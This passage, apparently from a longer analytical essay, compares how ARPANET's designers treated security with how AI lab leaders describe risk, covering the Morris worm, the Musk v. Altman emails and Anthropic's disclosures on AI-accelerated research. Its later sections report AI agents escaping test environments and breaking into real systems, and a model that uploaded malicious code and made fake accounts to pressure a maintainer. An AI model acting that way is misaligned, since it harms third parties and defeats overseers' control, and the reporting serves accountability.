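Clark stressed that a different order of goals would have produced an entirely different network. Security isn't one of the goals. He meant the seventh, which may look close to security, as a way to keep track of who used how much.

His list of requirements for a future network, drawn up around 2008, begins with security. In comments he added to the paper in 2013, he found it "somewhat odd" that the word had not come up, and wrote that it was now hard to reconstruct how he and his colleagues had been thinking. His admission that he couldn't explain the omission is a reason to trust the rest of his commentary, because many people in his position would have supplied an explanation.

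He may have been a little hard on himself. In 2013 he wrote that he had not hinted at malicious causes in his section on surviving failures. But a page earlier in the 1988 text, he had explained that survival came first because the military might use the network in a "hostile environment". Cerf remembered an exercise in which aircraft carrying radios reconnected pieces of the Internet after a simulated nuclear attack. The designers had thought hard about an enemy destroying the switches, but not about one attacking through the network itself.

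That choice shaped the network. When two computers exchange a file, something has to keep a record of which pieces have arrived. If the switches between them hold that record, destroying a switch can lose it. Clark and his colleagues kept it in the two computers at the ends, so the exchange could survive the loss of any number of switches as long as some route remained. Clark called this "fate-sharing", because the record disappears only if the computer that needs it does. He acknowledged that this required more trust in those computers. He reasoned that if the software in one of them failed, the programs on that machine would stop working. That is a fair description of an accident, but a person who takes over a computer can use it to attack the others.

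Clark's 1988 list is limited as evidence because it is itself a retrospective account, describing decisions that he and others had made up to fifteen years earlier. It is still more useful than most such accounts because he published it in August 1988, three months before an attack that changed how people in the field talked about security.

### How well the explanations hold up

The explanation that users were trusted is accurate for the first few years. In 1969 the network connected four research sites, and the people using it mostly knew one another or worked for someone who did. But trust of this kind weakens as a network grows. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that one user in a thousand would do damage if given the chance. The probability that a network with n users includes at least one such person is

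1 − 0.999ⁿ

or 18 per cent with 200 users and 86 per cent with 2,000. Even the builders of the ARPANET didn't trust everyone. According to *A Brief History of the Future* (2013), one reason they chose a particular Honeywell computer for the switches was that the maker could toughen it for military use, which would also protect it from curious graduate students. After Metcalfe's note, anyone who said that all the users were trustworthy was describing a hope.

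Cerf's explanation about encryption is well supported for the early 1970s. Ware had written in 1967 that secure communication was almost entirely limited to the military and government, and that satisfactory equipment was generally not available to anyone else. Encrypting every message would also have slowed the computers of the time. The explanation is weaker after November 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The government issued a public encryption standard two months later. Cerf's remark about five years' work fits these dates, since five years from 1973 is 1978. By then he could have reopened the design to add encryption, but this would have caused a long delay, and he admits that he preferred to finish.

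But encryption would have done little about the students in Los Angeles. It stops people from reading messages on the line, but someone who has guessed a password can log in over an encrypted line just as easily. When a leader explains why one defence was impractical, it helps to check which attack that defence would have prevented.

The need to get the network working is the explanation with the most support from the period. Roberts pressed the students to make decisions and get their software running. Kahn spent weeks at a time in Los Angeles, where he and Cerf flooded the network with traffic to prove that it would fail in ways its builders had said it wouldn't. The designers were therefore willing to look for faults. Delay also let competitors get ahead. Metcalfe lost patience with Cerf's efforts to get everyone to agree, and Xerox had its own system working first. Cerf thought TCP/IP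 won partly because Xerox kept that system secret. In The Register (2005), he calls a rival international standard, which he spent ten years fighting, "the greatest threat to the internet". A secure network that arrived several years late might have had no users.

This is a good reason to postpone security but not to forget it. Ware's task force had told ARPA in 1970 that adding it later would cost more. If Kaplan's story is right, Roberts's team asked to take things step by step, so a reader can check when the next step came. In the mid-1970s, ARPA paid for devices that encrypted classified messages crossing the ARPANET. It is hard to find a similar step for other users before the 1980s.

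### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the Internet. It guessed weak passwords, as Metcalfe's intruders had probably done. It also used a debugging feature that programmers had left switched on in a common mail program, the kind of trap-door that Ware's task force had described eighteen years earlier. It got in through a flaw in a program that looked up information about users, too. Once inside, it exploited the many computers that accepted logins from their neighbours without a password.

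The worm deleted nothing. It checked whether each computer was already running a copy, but Morris had worried that managers would fake the reply, so he programmed it to stay one time in seven even when the reply was yes. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use.

Almost every account says that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the Internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, has written that he was there when people came up with the figure. Someone guessed that the Internet had about 60,000 computers, and that the worm might have infected ten per cent of them. Even the size of the Internet was uncertain, because it was growing fast. Mark Lottor's later history of its size gives 33,000 computers in July 1988 and 56,000 in October. A tenth of the July figure would be 3,300. The astronomer Clifford Stoll, who surveyed the network himself, counted about 2,000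 infected machines in the first fifteen hours.

Whichever of these figures is right, nobody running the network could reasonably claim after that week not to know that one user with an ordinary account could disable a large part of it. DARPA responded within the month by paying for an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 1989 the board that oversaw the Internet's technical development, chaired by Clark, issued a two-page statement on ethics. The team was a practical defence, but the statement depended on users' good will, which Ware had advised against relying on in 1967.

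### Testing what was foreseeable

A leader could have foreseen a danger if the knowledge existed and was available to them. The network cases suggest also requiring that a warning described the danger closely enough for someone to act on it, and that it applied to the system as it was then, rather than as it later became. Whether the leader should have removed the danger is a separate question that depends on what the project would have had to give up to fix it. The answers differ for the three dangers that people usually combine under "security".

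The risk from outside intruders easily passes the test by December 1973. Metcalfe described the methods, the weak points and some of the damage in a note to the people responsible. Requiring callers to identify themselves would have been fairly easy, although it would have made the network less convenient and someone would have had to keep the lists. The leaders decided instead that each site should look after itself. Because that was a policy, though a weak one, the risk belongs under "raised and accepted". They acted on it later. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational sites to a separate network, partly for security, and logins for people dialling in were introduced at about the same time.

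Hostile users are a different case because they are authorized to use the network. Ware described them in 1967, and ARPA's task force examined them thoroughly, but only as a threat to the computer they were using. No well-known record from the 1970s shows the network's leaders asking what would happen if a user turned one computer against all the others. They knew enough to ask, since Roberts had sat on the task force and Metcalfe had told everyone that breaking into computers was easy. Roberts's team reportedly asked to leave the subject for later, so this danger fits best under "raised and set aside". The Asilomar biologists had announced which subjects they were excluding, but the network's designers left no comparable statement, and Clark could not remember one.

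Most of the wider harm to society, from fraud to mass surveillance, was never raised in the 1970s, and the leaders of that time could not reasonably have been expected to raise it. BTW Media's *The father of the internet interview with Vint Cerf* gives his view that nobody at first meant the ARPANET to be a public utility for the world. It had 213 computers in August 1981, according to Lottor's history. To predict online fraud against millions of people, a designer would have had to guess that the network would become something its sponsors had not asked for.

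The exception is the misuse of personal files, which people were already discussing. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) urged the government to settle on safeguards before collections of personal data spread, because the companies running them might not know or care what their clients did with the information. Cerf's first research job at UCLA was on a machine called the Snuper Computer, which monitored the performance of other machines. He told O'Neill that the name was unfortunate, because people were growing sensitive during the Vietnam War about what computers could do. In 1975, senators held hearings after a television report that the army had sent files on protesters over the ARPANET. The network's leaders therefore had reason to think about surveillance, even if they could not have imagined most of what followed.

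Their situation changed once they wanted the public to join. Cerf has said that by 1988 he was convinced the network should become a public good and was seeking permission to open it up. By the spring of 1990 he had connected it to MCI Mail, a commercial service he had helped to build. The users were no longer a group of geeks, and the worm had shown how much harm one user could do. From then on, it was fair to ask what he and his colleagues had done to protect people who knew nothing about computers.

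Cerf (2019) has since called for "a certain amount of liability" for harmful or irresponsible behaviour online, and compared it with how Americans were brought to wear seat belts. Ware (1974), in *Computer Privacy and Computer Security*, had already proposed a law covering the public sector that would make individuals liable for harm they caused by misusing personal information, although he also asked who would decide what counted as harm.

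## What AI lab leaders have said about risk, and how it has changed

The heads of AI companies have talked publicly about the technology's dangers for more than a decade, whereas the internet's designers said little about danger while they were building it. The outcome of AI is still unknown, so hindsight has had less chance to alter what these leaders say. But they are usually speaking to recruits, customers, investors or lawmakers, and a reader needs to know when they said something and to whom.

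Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman all have long records of statements about risk. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its AI division.

### What they have warned about

Altman published two blog posts on machine intelligence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, while he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that it need not be malevolent, since a system pursuing some other goal might wipe people out because it didn't care about them. He asked governments to watch companies' progress, require safeguards and pay for safety research. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Amodei,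 so the two men's early views are not entirely independent.

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, from a research non-profit called the Center for AI Safety, doesn't estimate how likely extinction is or propose a remedy, which made it easy for people who disagreed about both to sign.

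| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Musk, talk at MIT | If he had to guess, AI was probably the biggest existential threat |
| June 2016 | Amodei, research paper | Badly designed systems could cause accidents, and people could study these without assuming extreme scenarios |
| January 2023 | Altman, interview | The bad case was "lights out for all of us" |
| September 2023 | Suleyman, book | AI and synthetic biology could spread faster than anyone could contain them |
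| October 2023 | Amodei, podcast | 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| November 2023 | Altman, interview | He didn't think "we're all going to go extinct" |
| March 2024 | Musk, conference | 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI ends humanity |
| July 2025 | Hassabis, podcast | The risk was "non-zero", but he would not put a number on it |
| September 2025 | Amodei, conference | 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" |
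| September 2026 | Amodei, essay | The world should slow AI development down |

These percentages measure different things. Amodei's 2023 range included people misusing AI and countries fighting over it, whereas Musk was talking about the end of humanity. Neither man showed a calculation, so their figures are more like Groves's 60 per cent than Shea's step-by-step estimate for Apollo. Writers who repeat such remarks also tend to leave out the hedges. *Superintelligence FAQ* reports that Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat", but omits the "if I had to guess" and the "probably" from his MIT talk.

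Altman's emphasis has changed a great deal. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only downside he named was disruption to jobs. A Senate hearing in May 2023 had already shown how easily discussion of one danger can turn into discussion of another. Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity back to him and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman's answer was about jobs. When another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman said that the industry could do significant harm to the world. He didn't mention extinction in that answer, though he signed the one-sentence statement two weeks later.

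Amodei has worried about catastrophe more steadily but has changed his mind about what to do. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) pointed out that he had been making many of its warnings, such as the one about biological weapons, for years. He wrote that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successors. Yet he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on.

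Eight months later Amodei called for a global slowdown, in a 3,800-word essay described in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). In the meantime, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

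In an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei also said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. Like George Low's "we had all been blind", the phrase doesn't identify anyone in particular. In a second CBS News item, Amodei said he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. This is surprising because he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on AI's benefits, that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. He may have been thinking of an earlier period, but the essay is better evidence of what he expected.

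Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking every lab to pause its most advanced work for six months. He had registered xAI about two weeks earlier. In July 2025, when he launched one of xAI's models, he said he thought AI would probably be good for humanity, and that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and he co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman doubted that anyone could contain the technology but insisted that people had to try. Two years later he set up a team at Microsoft to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", which was supposed to stay under human control.

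### Why they built it anyway

In an email of 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and wrote that in that case it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". The comparison fits better than he may have intended, because that project's scientists had also feared that a rival was ahead.

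Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about their dangers. The *New York Times* reported that he used to answer questions about the dangers of his work with Oppenheimer's line about a "technically sweet" problem, but had stopped. He told the newspaper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. By calling this argument an excuse, Hinton conceded that it doesn't justify much. In his email, Altman gave nearly the same argument as a reason to start a laboratory.

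The argument was also weaker in 2015 than it is now. Altman thought he could hire many of the top 50 or so researchers. If so few people mattered, their decision to join another lab could well have changed the pace of AI development. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, raised the problem in a January 2018 email to Musk. He wrote that a lab that publishes its research but can't afford to compete with Google might be "making things worse", because Google could copy the results for free.

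A related argument is that if AI is coming anyway, careful people should be at the front. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI, have used the argument to explain why a company worried about AI builds it. Musk, who had helped start OpenAI, offered xAI as a safer alternative to it. Each founder may have been right about the others, but all of them called the race dangerous and together they added three competitors to it.

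Leaders have used China to support different conclusions. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article on Beijing's plans and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". That worry about theft supports secrecy better than speed. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed with him and sketched a path from non-profit to company to government project. By September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was citing China as the reason not to slow down: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

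The last common reason is that the benefits are too large to give up. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI could pack 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. This is the only reason that would apply even if nobody else were building AI. By itself, it justifies hurrying only if one counts the people who would die waiting for the cures.

In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. But in the same email he said OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. More than eight years later, Pachocki warned that no lab had done so. If Brockman's colleagues shared his optimism, racing would have seemed much less dangerous to them than it was.

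### Musk's lawsuit

Much of this correspondence is public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and said she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot". The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk announced an appeal and that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise.

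The court also did not examine whether AI is dangerous. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the judge told the lawyers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). She stopped an expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from giving his opinion on how likely a catastrophe was, The Mendocino Voice reported. She thought the case came down to whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). What the leaders had said about danger mattered mainly as evidence about their character, as it had at Oppenheimer's hearing.

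The emails were written at the time, but people with a case to win chose which ones to release. OpenAI published some in March 2024, in a post written by several co-founders, according to Fortune (2024). It published more the following winter to show that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company with himself in charge, according to Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails*. Others come from the court file, and some passages are still blacked out.

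Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who advised both OpenAI and Musk, reported that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, thought donations could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman was confident only of tens of millions. By December 2018 Musk was telling them that even hundreds of millions wouldn't be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately". Altman's claim fits what they believed by the end of 2018 better than what they believed when they first discussed the change.

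Brockman also kept private notes. Fortune (2026) quotes one from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Brockman then wrote that they could not say they were committed to this if things were different three months later. Because he wasn't writing for an audience, the notes are strong evidence that he was thinking about money, but he could have wanted a billion dollars and still been afraid of AI.

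He and Sutskever had already admitted something similar. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk and Altman that hopes of a financial return had been driving their decisions, and that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success". The four were negotiating over who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can outdo people at most valuable work. They warned that the proposed terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control", and reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship". They hadn't spoken up earlier because they were afraid of losing Musk as a partner. Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough," and the deal fell through.

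For weeks the founders had neglected a danger that OpenAI existed to prevent, and they said so at the time. A leader probably wouldn't describe this so frankly in a memoir. The negotiation collapsed once Brockman and Sutskever raised the danger, so nobody had to decide whether to accept it.

In the same email, they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he was after. In court in 2026, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. He ran a competing company by then, but the email makes it harder to dismiss his testimony as a later grievance. Musk's concern for safety was also attacked. An OpenAI employee testified that when he challenged Musk about safety, Musk called him a "jackass", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). That witness still worked for the company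 Musk was suing.

### The promise of openness

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should be "made freely available to everyone", as quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*. In a part of the interview that the Future of Life Institute reproduced, he said that "many, many AIs" would be able to stop the occasional bad actor. Six days after the launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared this approach to sending every household instructions for a nuclear device that explodes if anyone builds it slightly wrong.

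On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted sent Musk a link to that article and warned him that openness might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

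So the founders had a reason for openness that they didn't give Levy's readers. Musk had been just as blunt before the launch, writing that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract talented people. The promised funding served a similar purpose. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's spending, and he offered to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI later said the non-profit had raised about $135 million, including less than $45 million from Musk.

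The founders had raised the danger of openness before the launch and made some provision for it, but they played it down while they were hiring. In June 2015 Altman expected a continuing discussion about what to release, and in November he planned to require board approval before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft reply to a *Wired* fact-checker that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI told the public to expect it to publish less. It would therefore go too far to say that the founders never meant to share their work or that they hid their doubts completely.

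OpenAI published the January exchange because Musk's "Yup" suggested he had known all along. The exchange embarrassed the company on one point but helped it on another, so it is only partly an admission against interest.

### Interviews for books

Leaders have also begun to look back on events in interviews with authors they choose. In May 2025 Altman said that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two forthcoming books, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. Karen Hao wrote the more critical *Empire of AI* without the company's cooperation. Hagey's biography and Hao's book probably differ partly because different people talked to each writer.

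Musk's best-known story about OpenAI's origins appears in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography. In it, Google's co-founder Larry Page accuses Musk at a birthday party of being a "speciesist" for caring whether machines replaced people. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard such an argument, described it in print in 2017, so the quarrel very probably took place. Isaacson dates the party to 2013, but the *New York Times* puts it in July 2015. If the newspaper is right, the quarrel can't have led to OpenAI, because Altman proposed the lab that May and Musk replied "Agree on all" to a detailed plan on 24 June.

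### The softer forecasts about jobs

In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that both men had retreated from their warnings about unemployment. In May 2026, Altman told the head of an Australian bank that he was delighted to have been "pretty wrong" in expecting AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then. Amodei said that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would do the other 10 per cent, which would expand to fill their time. Their companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars each.

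The earlier statements were milder than the word "apocalypse" suggests. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs within one to five years. Only a year of that period had passed. Rogelberg omits "entry-level" and reports the claim as half of white-collar jobs. Altman said in June 2025 that "a lot of jobs will go away", but also that people had always been good at finding new things to do.

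In May 2026 Amodei returned to a reassuring argument he had made in October 2024, before his alarming one. He had written in *Machines of Loving Grace* that while AI did only 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent would expand to employ almost everyone. He added that this would stop being true in the long run, as AI became better and cheaper.

His two predictions can even rest on the same view of AI. If output is measured as a multiple of what people produced before, then

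workers needed = output × (1 − share automated)

where 1 means as many workers as before. With 90 per cent automated, a tenfold rise in output keeps everybody employed. If output rises only fivefold, half the jobs disappear. The optimistic version depends on customers wanting ten times as much of whatever the workers make, which is plausible for software and much less so for tax returns.

New evidence could explain the change of tone. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no significant shift in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs in less than five months of 2026, compared with 124,000 in all of 2025. Some of them blamed AI, though companies that had hired too many people may prefer that explanation. Altman's own example was that he had tried letting AI answer his messages and gone back to doing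 it himself, but one person's experience is poor evidence about the labour market.

New incentives could also explain the change. A company about to sell shares has reason not to alarm voters and regulators, but investors might pay more for a product that can replace half the workers in an office. Someone determined to see a sales motive could find one in both the warnings of 2025 and the reassurances of 2026, so that explanation is little help in choosing between them.

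A better test is to look at a leader whose company has no share sale coming. Suleyman of Microsoft, which has been public since 1986, predicted that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months. His forecast fits the idea that the planned share sales made the difference, but he is only one person, and Microsoft may have a commercial reason to predict automation because it sells office software. A spring 2026 briefing note from lawyers at either company planning a share sale would be stronger evidence than this comparison.

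Altman probably changed his mind somewhat, since he gave a reason and added that the job losses "still may" come. Amodei's position changed less, though the share sale may have affected which half of his argument he emphasised.

### Whether talk of extinction is sales talk

Critics go further and say that the warnings of extinction are marketing. They argue that a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, which impresses customers and investors. They also say that fear of the distant future draws attention away from present harms and may encourage rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

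Many of these people, however, gave the same warnings before they had an AI product to sell. Musk spoke at MIT fourteen months before OpenAI's launch, and Altman published his blog post ten months before it. By August 2015 Musk had given $10 million for research on the dangers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Their private emails sound worried too. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

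The companies with the most to sell have also tended to play down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called Musk's fears "hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven. If fear were such a good sales pitch, Huang would probably use it. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Altman talked less about extinction as OpenAI grew.

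This is a good defence of what the founders believed in 2015 but a weaker one of what they say now, because a sincere belief can become useful to the person who holds it. Even in 2015 Altman had interests of his own. That June he told Musk he planned to hold back a public letter on regulation until their lab was under way, then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed. In his January 2018 email, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed work on safety among the ways to keep it. He appears to have cared about safety and also seen it as useful strategy.

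Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to explain as salesmanship than a warning alone would be, because a slowdown would cost Anthropic money. It would lose less if its rivals had to slow down too, which is what he asked for. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has said that technology companies often say one thing publicly and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which he said had worked in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

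## Checking what AI lab leaders say

Bores compared what AI companies say in public with what they pay lobbyists to do. Readers can make similar comparisons using the checks that worked on Stimson's article and Wilson's lessons. These checks are harder to apply to AI lab leaders because they are still in charge and their companies hold most of the documents.

### Outsiders who have seen the records

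The best check on a leader's account is a record not written for the public. If that record is secret, the next best check is an outsider who has read it.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with a bot, Zinner (2026) explains that to reach the threshold, the company would have to make two years' progress at its earlier pace in a single year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress. Anthropic has warned investors that as AI does more of this work, people may lose sight of processes they need to understand and control.

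In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

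It was true that 1.97 is "less than 2", just as it was true that Stimson had been told to expect terrible casualties, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The public version therefore wasn't clearly wrong about the speed, but it left out how unsure the company was.

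METR published a broader study on the same day, but its headline figure doesn't test the August wording. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. The staff concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. But the pace could have risen between July and October, and only the 1.97 comes from numbers Anthropic already had when it wrote the August report.

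The October estimate is also imprecise. On a score that combines many benchmarks, METR found that progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the safety policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is fair, since a guide to speeding up AI research would help rivals and might quicken the race that Amodei wants to slow,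 but withholding the material also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Unlike most authors whose books have been through a security review, METR could tell readers where the cuts were and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic's documents for its share sale give another dated record, because the company had to file each revision publicly.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
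|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Technical document for the model Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

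The last two entries are consistent because Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this, and Zinner explains that it should because a benchmark score arrives after the research that produced it, so a company that waits for scores may act too late. But Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other things, from METR's study, so readers can't judge whether the company decided well or whether it could have done so in August.

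Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and read METR's study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version, so her reading adds little independent support. Her arithmetic is more useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which seems hard to square with progress that has only doubled. Cotra points out that better methods are one ingredient of progress and computing power is another. For overall progress to double, researchers would have to improve their methods perhaps two to three times as fast. They also need computing power to test each idea. If labour and experiments matter about equally, then

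speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)²

which gives four to nine times. She raises this to about ten, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The polls were casual, with staff voting by emoji, and METR gave them little weight. Still, "twice as fast" and "twelve times as fast" could both describe the same company in the same month, and a leader could truthfully give one figure to a regulator and the other to a customer.

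It isn't obvious which figure Anthropic would prefer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan. The acceleration is therefore a danger under the safety policy but attractive to investors. A company selling shares can also be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so a warning in a prospectus partly protects the people who wrote it. For both reasons, the statement of 10 November is a weaker admission than it seems. The sentence added on 2 November deserves more weight, because it is an admission of a specific failure, which doesn't help sell shares.

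Anthropic's leaders have raised this risk, but on 10 November they were still "evaluating the implications", so nobody can yet say whether they acted on it or accepted it.

### Moving the limit

Wilson's team raised its limit for ammonia in the blood before Jesse Gelsinger joined the trial, and Anthropic's changes to its safety thresholds raise a similar question. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change for weapons. The old threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged that its models may give such people significant help but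 do not meet the new threshold, so they might well have met the old one.

A company can have good reasons to change a limit in its policy, such as wording that was too vague to apply. Anthropic listed its changes near the front of its report, whereas the FDA accused Wilson of leaving his changes out of the list he gave the ethics board. But checking whether a company has kept its promises requires comparing its models with the policy in force when it made those promises.

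Outside criticism may have had some influence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crude to reveal much. An outside review is most useful when the reviewer has disagreed with the company before.

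### Admissions about the security tests

With an admission, it helps to know who discovered the problem, what the speaker had to lose, and whether the explanation fits the facts.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by the company, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

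Anthropic cited the misconfiguration, but it also judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. A company interested only in its reputation could have left that judgment out. Because Anthropic was criticizing its own product shortly before a share sale, the criticism deserves more weight than the accompanying reassurance that the models had not tried to conceal anything.

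The reassurance covered only those four cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case. During its test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted. In an assessment published in October, Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Someone who had read only the September document would have thought the models were careless but honest.

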